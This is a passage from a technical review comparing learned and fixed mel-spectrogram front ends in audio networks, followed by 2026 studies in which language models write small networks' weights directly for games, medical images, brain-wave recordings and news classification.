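Free filters made almost twice as many errors as mel bands on TIMIT, the smaller dataset, and about a third fewer on LibriSpeech. Dataset size may not be the only reason for this reversal. LibriSpeech also has five times as many speakers to tell apart, which may make the pitch detail lost in mel bands more important. Ravanelli and Bengio also chose every network's settings on TIMIT and reused them on LibriSpeech.

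SincNet roughly matched the better of the other two on each dataset. Adjustable wavelets similarly gave image networks some of the benefits of both approaches. SincNet's filters started with cut-off frequencies spaced on the mel scale and became concentrated in three frequency regions, around the pitch of the voice and the two main resonances of vowels.

### Learning every step

LEAF, a network stage designed by Zeghidour and colleagues at Google, can adjust every step of the mel recipe. It uses one-dimensional Gabor filters, each a pure tone under a bell-shaped window. Each filter has one number for its centre frequency, one for its width, and one for how much to average its output over time. Instead of taking a logarithm, LEAF divides each band by its own recent average, which suppresses steady background noise, and then raises the result to a power. Training sets the strength of both operations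 separately for each band.

Zeghidour and colleagues had first tried filters with every weight free. These overfitted, and their frequency responses came out spiky and scattered.

Across eight tasks, including recognising emotions, instruments and birdsong, LEAF averaged 76.9% accuracy and mel features 73.9%. About three-quarters of the total gain came from two tasks, identifying languages and emotions. Swapping the parts separately shows that the filters contributed little:

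| Final step | Mel filters | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| Learned compression | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Learned compression and learned averaging speed | 76.0% | 76.9% |

Adding learned compression to fixed mel filters gained 2.5 points, while learning the filters gained at most 0.9. The steps after the filters mattered more than the filters' values, as in Jarrett and colleagues' image networks.

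LEAF and mel features performed almost equally well on AudioSet, a collection of about two million sound clips, so even plenty of data did not give the learned filters a clear advantage. But LEAF, like mel features, squares and averages its filter responses, so the result does not show that the information lost in those steps is unimportant.

Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022), in *EfficientLEAF*, repeated much of the comparison with a better training schedule, which started with steps ten times as large and reduced them when progress stalled. They also gave the mel features a different normalisation. The advantage of LEAF became inconsistent:

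| Task | Mel, 2021 | LEAF, 2021 | Mel, retest | LEAF, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 92.4% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Language | 76.5% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 91.5% |
| Emotion | 49.1% | 57.8% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| Musical instrument | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 69.2% |
| Musical pitch | 91.5% | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.2% |

The two studies divided the recordings differently, so the columns are not strictly comparable between years. On emotion, the smallest dataset, with about 5,100 training recordings, LEAF was almost nine points ahead in the earlier study and almost nine behind in the later one. Its remaining lead on languages is doubtful too, because mel features did better on the validation recordings, 79.8% to 74.2%. Mel features were also more than 300 times as fast as LEAF to compute and train through.

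*Exploring Filterbank Learning for Keyword Spotting* (2020) had likewise found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between learned filters and designed speech features.

### Filters that barely move

In both studies, LEAF's filters ended up close to the mel scale, where they had started. That could mean the mel scale is nearly ideal, or that training has trouble moving the filters. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, tested these explanations by starting LEAF from four filter arrangements. Two, mel and bark, imitate human hearing. The third spaced the filters evenly, and the fourth placed them at random.

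One task was to detect speech in noisy recordings, and the other was to identify 397 species of bird. The researchers measured how far each filter's frequency response moved during training, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap with the original). They also trained versions with the filters fixed and the compression still learnable. Speech detection has an F1 score, which counts both missed speech and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector:

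| Starting filters | Speech: movement | F1, fixed | F1, learned | Birds: movement | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.841 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6% | 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1% | 71.5% |

Filters that started away from the mel scale mostly kept their original arrangement, whereas they should have moved towards the mel scale if it were ideal. The random filters for birdsong did change substantially, but towards even spacing, and evenly spaced filters scored best on both tasks. So when filters start on the mel scale and stay there, that is not evidence that the mel scale is best.

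The later layers may be able to adapt to any reasonable set of filters, leaving little to gain from adjusting the filters during training. This fits the bird results, where all four versions finished within two points of each other. It doesn't explain speech detection, where the random filters finished well behind because training didn't reach better filters of the same form. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner found that larger training steps let some filter settings converge but lowered accuracy, so they are not an easy remedy. By contrast, training had moved random image wavelets towards the designed arrangement and made them much more accurate.

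Training the evenly spaced filters for speech raised the F1 score from 0.841 to 0.862, even though these filters moved least of all. But a log-mel spectrogram with no learned parts scored 0.847, better than any of the fixed versions with learned compression. On a second measure of speech detection, which doesn't depend on the detector's threshold, the spectrogram beat every version of LEAF.

How learned filters compare with mel features also depends on the training signal. In *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022), LEAF matched mel features when the network trained with AudioSet's labels, but scored 14 percentage points higher when the network learned from unlabelled sound and a linear classifier then used its features. *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (2018) reports that its learned filters followed a scale shaped like the mel scale but with more filters at low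 frequencies, and suggests that the mel scale is not the best one for speech.

### How much data a learned stage needs

The most direct test of dataset size comes from music. Pons, Nieto and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end learning for music audio tagging at scale*, trained networks to label songs by genre, mood, instruments and other attributes. One network took mel spectrograms, and its next layer had filters shaped to detect timbre and rhythm. The other took the raw waveform and applied a deep stack of filters only three samples long. Both had the same later layers. The scores measure how well the networks find the songs that have each label, with 100% for a perfect result:

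| Dataset | Training songs or clips | Mel | Waveform |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagnaTagATune | under 26,000 | 38.1% | 34.7% |
| Million Song Dataset | about 200,000 | 31.2% | 28.5% |
| Private collection | 100,000 | 52.7% | 52.8% |
| Private collection | 500,000 | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| Private collection | 1,000,000 | 59.9% | 61.2% |

The first two datasets have different labels, so only the last three rows show the effect of size alone. In the private collection, the waveform network overtook the mel network between 500,000 and a million songs. The near tie at 100,000 songs doesn't fit a simple crossover, in which the mel network's advantage would have been largest there. Each figure for the private collection averages three runs, but the paper gives no measure of variation between them. The mel network's later filters also had shapes based on prior knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the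 effect of the spectrogram.

For speech, the gap between learned and fixed filters can close with far less data. Vieting and colleagues trained speech recognisers on 311 hours of telephone calls, using either log-mel features or two convolutional layers that learned from the waveform. With standard training, the learned version got 12.4% of words wrong on the final test, compared with 11.5% for log-mel. The learned version fitted the training data better but did worse on held-out calls, so it was overfitting.

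The researchers then varied the tempo of the training recordings and blanked out parts of the sound before the first stage. This avoids two problems with the usual method, which blanks out neighbouring bands after the first stage: neighbouring learned filters need not detect similar frequencies, and trainable layers on both sides of the blanks can learn to get around them. With these changes, the learned version's error fell to 11.3%, compared with 11.2% for the best log-mel version. As with small image datasets, better training removed most of the built-in stage's advantage.

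The learned filters themselves may not have caused the overfitting. They had only about 21,000 weights, but they output 750 numbers per time step, compared with 80 for the log-mel stage. The larger output enlarged a later layer from 1.3 million to 12.3 million weights. A learned stage with 80 outputs would have been a cleaner comparison.

Learned filters can outperform fixed ones even on a small dataset if they start close to the mel design. In *Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition*, Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues (2017) initialised filters to approximate mel filters, then trained them on TIMIT. The trained filters consistently outperformed comparable fixed mel filters at recognising speech sounds, and did best when training could adjust every step. In the later LEAF experiments, however, the same kind of filters scored an average of one point lower than mel filters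 across the eight tasks.

The crossover size for sound therefore depends on the task, how freely the filters can change and how well the researchers train the network.

### Large speech models

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, uses a fixed mel stage. *Au-M-ol* (2026) builds a medical system on Whisper's second large version and describes the input as 80 mel bands over 30 seconds, or a grid of 80 by 3,000 numbers. The third large version uses 128 bands. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) takes its sound encoder, the network that processes the spectrogram, from that third version and keeps it frozen throughout training.

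Meta's wav2vec 2.0 (2020) instead learns several convolutional layers on the raw waveform, using unlabelled speech. Meta kept those layers frozen when fine-tuning the network on labelled speech. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that the layers' output was already very similar to log-mel features.

Most of the current models described here still use mel input, though they are trained on far more data than any crossover found so far would require. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a 128-band mel spectrogram followed by an encoder trained on 40 million hours of sound. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with 20 million hours. A shortage of data can't be why these models keep the fixed stage. More likely, they keep it because it takes little compute and loses little useful information.

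Engineers are also still refining the fixed stage. *BAT* (2026) replaces the usual logarithm and normalisation with a decibel scale and rescales each recording separately, so users don't need statistics from their whole dataset.

The two smallest Gemma 4 models use mel input and a sound encoder that stays frozen while the language model trains (Gemma Team, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). The 12-billion-parameter model uses neither. It cuts the waveform into chunks of 640 samples (40 milliseconds) and multiplies each by one learned matrix before passing the result to the language model. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains this design as a way to avoid the delay and memory use of separate encoders, not to improve accuracy.

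The 12-billion-parameter model translates speech into English about as well as the 4.5-billion-parameter model, which has an encoder. But Harwath and colleagues cite a test on GigaSpeech recordings in which it got 23.9% of words wrong, compared with 11 to 12% for the two smaller models. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, also found it unstable on noisy meetings, where its output was often a refusal or a message that no speech was detected.

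The missing encoder seems a more likely cause than the missing spectrogram. Inkling-Small, a model from Thinking Machines, also has no encoder but receives mel features, rounded to a limited set of levels. When Harwath and colleagues used the first 12 layers of each model as a speech encoder, Inkling's features gave a word error rate of 19.1% and Gemma's gave 9.6%. An older dedicated encoder, HuBERT Base, gave 6.4%. The models differ in many other ways, but a model given raw waveforms can clearly produce better features than one given mel input.

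A pretrained encoder also matters less with more training data. Fan and colleagues fed log-mel features almost directly into a language model and compared it with a version that had a pretrained encoder. The model without the encoder had a relative increase in error rate of 11.3%, which fell to 3.8% after training on about ten times as much speech. Both versions kept the mel stage, so the result applies only to the learned layers above it.

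Gemma's first layers largely relearn the mel stage. Harwath and colleagues compared each layer's output with log-mel features, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. The score was very low for the raw input and reached 0.95 by the third of the model's 48 layers. Those layers may encode other information too, and they also process text and images. Still, a formula with no trained weights could have supplied most of what they compute from sound at this stage. Harwath and colleagues did not train a version of the model on mel input, so it is unknown whether doing so would free capacity.

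## Networks whose filters a language model wrote

In November 2026 researchers began testing large language models as a source of built-in filters. Given a description of a task, the language model writes a network's weights as text, with no training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT introduced this practice in a blog post on 2 November and called it weight-space programming. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, for a network that plays a small version of the video game Breakout. Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network of the same design trained for 500 million steps.

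In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They think the trained network was probably a weak comparison, because another group had reached 679 on this game with well-tuned training, though perhaps with different scoring. Astra also wrote equally good networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that the researchers had invented, so it was not reproducing a network from memory.

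If this worked for images, someone with few labelled examples could get filters suited to their task without knowing how to design them.

### Ten filters for medical images

*Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging* (Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with filters written by a language model that is small enough to write out in full. Ten 3×3 filters slide over a greyscale image of 28×28 pixels. The network replaces negative responses with zero and averages each feature map over blocks of 4×4 pixels, which leaves a 7×7 grid. A linear read-out then computes a weighted sum of the 490 averages for each possible answer. The filters have 100 weights in total, including one constant (a "bias") per filter. The whole network has 591 weights for a yes-or-no question and up to 6,974 for a task with 14 answers.

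Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, each wrote three networks per task. Both received a description of the network and the task, but no images, tools or feedback.

In one of Opus's networks for breast ultrasound, pixels run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). One filter has nine weights of −1/9 and a bias of −0.3, so it responds only where the average brightness is below −0.3, as it often is inside a tumour. A completely black patch gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Near the centre of the image, the read-out multiplies this response by −0.3, so each black grid cell lowers the total by 0.21. The total starts at 1.2, and a negative total means "malignant", so six black cells are enough if nothing else raises the total. Another filter detects edges that are dark above and bright below, because a bright area under a lump is typical of harmless cysts.

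Lindholz and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, the ranking measure from the earlier studies of X-rays and retinas, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For tasks with several classes or findings, the AUC is an average over them. The last two columns show the same network after ordinary training:

| Task | Written by Opus | Written by Astra | Trained, 256 labels | Trained, full set |
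|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 findings | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.654 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 0.822 | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.934 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.670 | 0.677 | 0.820 | 0.841 |
| Organs in CT, seen from below | 0.782 | 0.763 | 0.896 | 0.982 |
| Organs in CT, seen from the front | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.908 | 0.983 |
| Organs in CT, seen from the side | 0.759 | 0.721 | 0.875 | 0.957 |
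| Average of these six | 0.719 | 0.711 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
| Uterus MRI | 0.764 | 0.136 | not tested | 0.996 (117 labels) |

The written networks did better than chance on all of the first six tasks. Networks trained on 256 images did better still, except on the 14 chest findings, where the two nearly tied. Training also used separate labelled images to decide when to stop, so it needed more than 256 labels.

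The networks with filters written by a language model also beat MedSigLIP, a large pretrained medical model, on five of the six tasks. But MedSigLIP classified enlarged 28×28 images by matching them to short text descriptions, with no labelled examples. Lindholz and colleagues did not train a classifier on MedSigLIP's features, which is what someone with 256 labelled images would normally do.

The language models had seen no images, but they had some knowledge of the datasets. Opus's reply for breast ultrasound gave the share of normal or benign images as about 73% (the true share is 73.1%), although the prompt did not include this figure. The uterus images are a better test of general medical knowledge because they had been public only since February 2026.

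### How one model got the answer backwards

The uterus task was to tell from computer-generated MRI images whether the body of the uterus bends forwards or backwards against the cervix. The prompt did not give the orientation of the images, but both language models guessed it correctly. They also treated a line slanting like a backslash as a sign of a forward bend and one slanting like a forward slash as a sign of a backward bend.

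Opus's networks measured this slant across the whole image. Astra's followed the medical definition of a bend more literally, as an angle between two lines. They compared the slant in the upper part of the image with the slant in the lower part, on the assumption that the lower part showed the canal of the cervix. These images are not laid out that way. The lower part apparently shows much the same slant that Opus's networks measured, and Astra's networks counted it as evidence for the opposite answer. Using only the bottom three rows of the grid, Astra's networks scored between 0.12 and 0.24, while Opus's scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

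Reversing the answers of Astra's networks would turn their average of 0.136 into 0.864, above Opus's score. Their filters had therefore picked up useful information, and the error was in the read-out. A few labelled images would have been enough to reveal the error.

### Textbook filters and trained filters

For the uterus task, Opus wrote four edge detectors at different angles and left the other six filters at zero. Astra used all ten, including one that copies the image, one that compares a pixel with its surroundings, and several that detect diagonal lines and edges. The filters learned by training on 117 images were smooth, mixed patterns that don't match any standard filter.

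The trained network was far more accurate, but this doesn't show that its filters were better, because training had also set the read-out. The choice of filters could still matter in this network, because the network replaces negative responses with zero before combining the responses, so the read-out cannot make up for a poor set of filters the way direct mixing can.

Lindholz and colleagues tested only networks that a language model had written in full. They did not train a read-out on fixed written filters, and they say they did not test written weights as a starting point for training, so their results don't show whether a language model can supply a useful first layer. Researchers could answer that question by training only the read-out on the same 256 images, using written, random and standard edge filters in turn.

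### Photographs, digits and brain waves

Written networks do much worse on everyday photographs. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) had Opus write eight kinds of network for CIFAR-10, including five simple designs with named colour and edge filters. All eight scored between 21% and 28%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The same designs scored 22% to 33% after training on 100 labelled images and 49% to 71% after training on 45,000.

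In tests by Goworek and colleagues, networks that Astra wrote without seeing any images classified an average of 49.6% of handwritten digits correctly. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82.0%, and training the same network gave 96.7%. In Astra's networks, the first layer detected strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second layer matched those responses to several versions of each digit. These networks recognised 74 to 86% of zeros and ones but only about a fifth of nines.

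An edge detector is much easier to write than rules for combining edges into a cat or the digit 9, for both language models and people. A language model could write only the early layers and the rest could be trained, but neither study tested this.

For their best image result, Ok and Lee used DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, to sort image patches into 256 types. Opus looked at five images containing each type and wrote a table linking the types to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table scored 96.1%, but one trained on 100 labelled images scored 95.8%, so most of the accuracy came from the pretrained features.

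Recordings of brain waves suit written filters better, because textbooks describe which frequencies matter. Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, had Opus write a network of 2,730 weights that detects whether a person's eyes are open or closed. Its first layer separates each electrode's signal into frequency bands. The later layers compare the strength of the alpha rhythm (roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second) at the back of the head with that of neighbouring bands. A relatively strong alpha rhythm there is a sign that the eyes are closed.

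| Network | People in the recordings used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Opus | 5 | 83.4% |
| Trained | 5 | 70.4% |
| Trained | 10 | 74.0% |
| Trained | 30 | 80.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The written network did about as well as one trained on six times as many people. On a second task, telling left-fist from right-fist movements, it did better than a network trained on 10 people but worse than one trained on 30. Opus could study recordings from five people and run its network on them up to 100 times, so its design drew on data. Each result comes from a single written network. Still, the results suggest that a language model can supply good detectors when the useful pattern is simple and well documented.

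### Games with exact rules

The advantage of weights written by a language model is clearest in games. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) used 20 families of unpublished puzzle games, each displayed as a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. Language models wrote the 57,289 weights of a convolutional network and could revise them up to three times after seeing where the network failed. Networks written by the language model Astra completed 56% of attempts at levels Astra had not seen. When the same network learned its weights from the levels shown to the language models, it completed at most 11%.

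The written first layers also worked better when the appearance of levels changed. Most of their colour-reading filters applied one pattern to many colours or repeated the same detector for several colours, whereas the learned first layers had a different pattern for each of the 16 colours. When Lehmann redrew familiar levels in a new style, a network trained to imitate perfect play dropped from 92% to 13%. On average, Astra's written networks lost one percentage point from a new style, and those of the other three leading language models lost no more than eight.

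But the language models had the games' source code, which gives the exact rules and shows how the program draws each object. The learning networks had only 15 to 30 starting positions per family, plus variations on them. Lehmann therefore describes the result as a comparison of access to information, not a test of learning as such. When training included the test levels, the same network completed 90% of attempts, so it was capable of playing well.

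A language model has to guess how a textbook description of pneumonia will appear in a 28×28 image, because no source code specifies it. A reasonable guess can fail, as it did in Astra's uterus networks. Where exact rules exist, an ordinary program may be better than a network. Python programs written by the same four language models completed 97 to 100% of the attempts.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar divide in 1,461 problems that involved writing, changing or analysing small networks. Astra solved all 448 problems in which the supplied weights determined the answer, but only 514 of the 742 that depended on real data it had not seen. This limit may not last, since its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 14 of 15 photograph problems from tasks that Astra had found especially hard, while Astra solved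 one. But most of these problems involved existing networks, so they provide little evidence about writing new filters.

### Training from written weights

Designed wavelets often worked better when training could adjust them, so written weights might too. In Lehmann's games they did not. Lehmann continued training 18 of the written networks with PPO, a standard method that learns from rewards, and also tested how they responded to random changes:

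| Change to the written weights | Attempts completed on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random noise, a ten-millionth of the typical weight | 31% |
| Random noise, a ten-thousandth of the typical weight | 5% |
| PPO, at the first check | 4% |
| Random change of the same size as PPO's | 6% |

PPO's first update did damage mainly because of its size, not its direction, since a random change of the same size did about as much damage. About 97% of the weights in such networks are exactly zero, and much of the damage from the smallest noise came from changing those zeros. The network also applies one of its layers 128 times per move, so small errors can build up.

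Two language models wrote weights that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise. But PPO's first update to those weights was 10 to 100 times larger than the noise they could tolerate, and it removed most of their success. Much smaller training steps did less damage, but the networks still ended up worse than they had started. The games gave a reward only for finishing a level, which makes learning difficult. Lehmann did not try further training on correct moves.

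Training worked much better in Ok and Lee's test on news articles. Opus wrote a convolutional network that sorts articles into four topics, using only the topic names and a list of 2,000 common words. Ok and Lee then trained it on labelled articles and compared it with the same network started from random weights:

| Labelled articles | Random start | Written start |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 83.9% |
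| 100 | 45.4% | 84.4% |
| 10,000 | 84.3% | 86.2% |

With 100 articles, the network that started with written filters led by 39 points, but it had nearly all of that lead before training began. With 10,000 articles, it led by about two points. Ok and Lee also used 2,000 other labelled articles to choose the training settings, so the middle row is not a true 100-label result. Individual words also indicate an article's topic much better than individual edges indicate what a photograph shows.

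Ok and Lee trained every layer, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of the written filters, and they report no similar test on images. Anyone who tries one with Opus's uterus network will first have to deal with its six unused filters. A filter whose weights are all zero produces no response, so training doesn't change its read-out weights. If those are also zero, training doesn't change the filter either, and all six would stay at zero. Replacing them with small random filters would let the network learn patterns that Opus left out.
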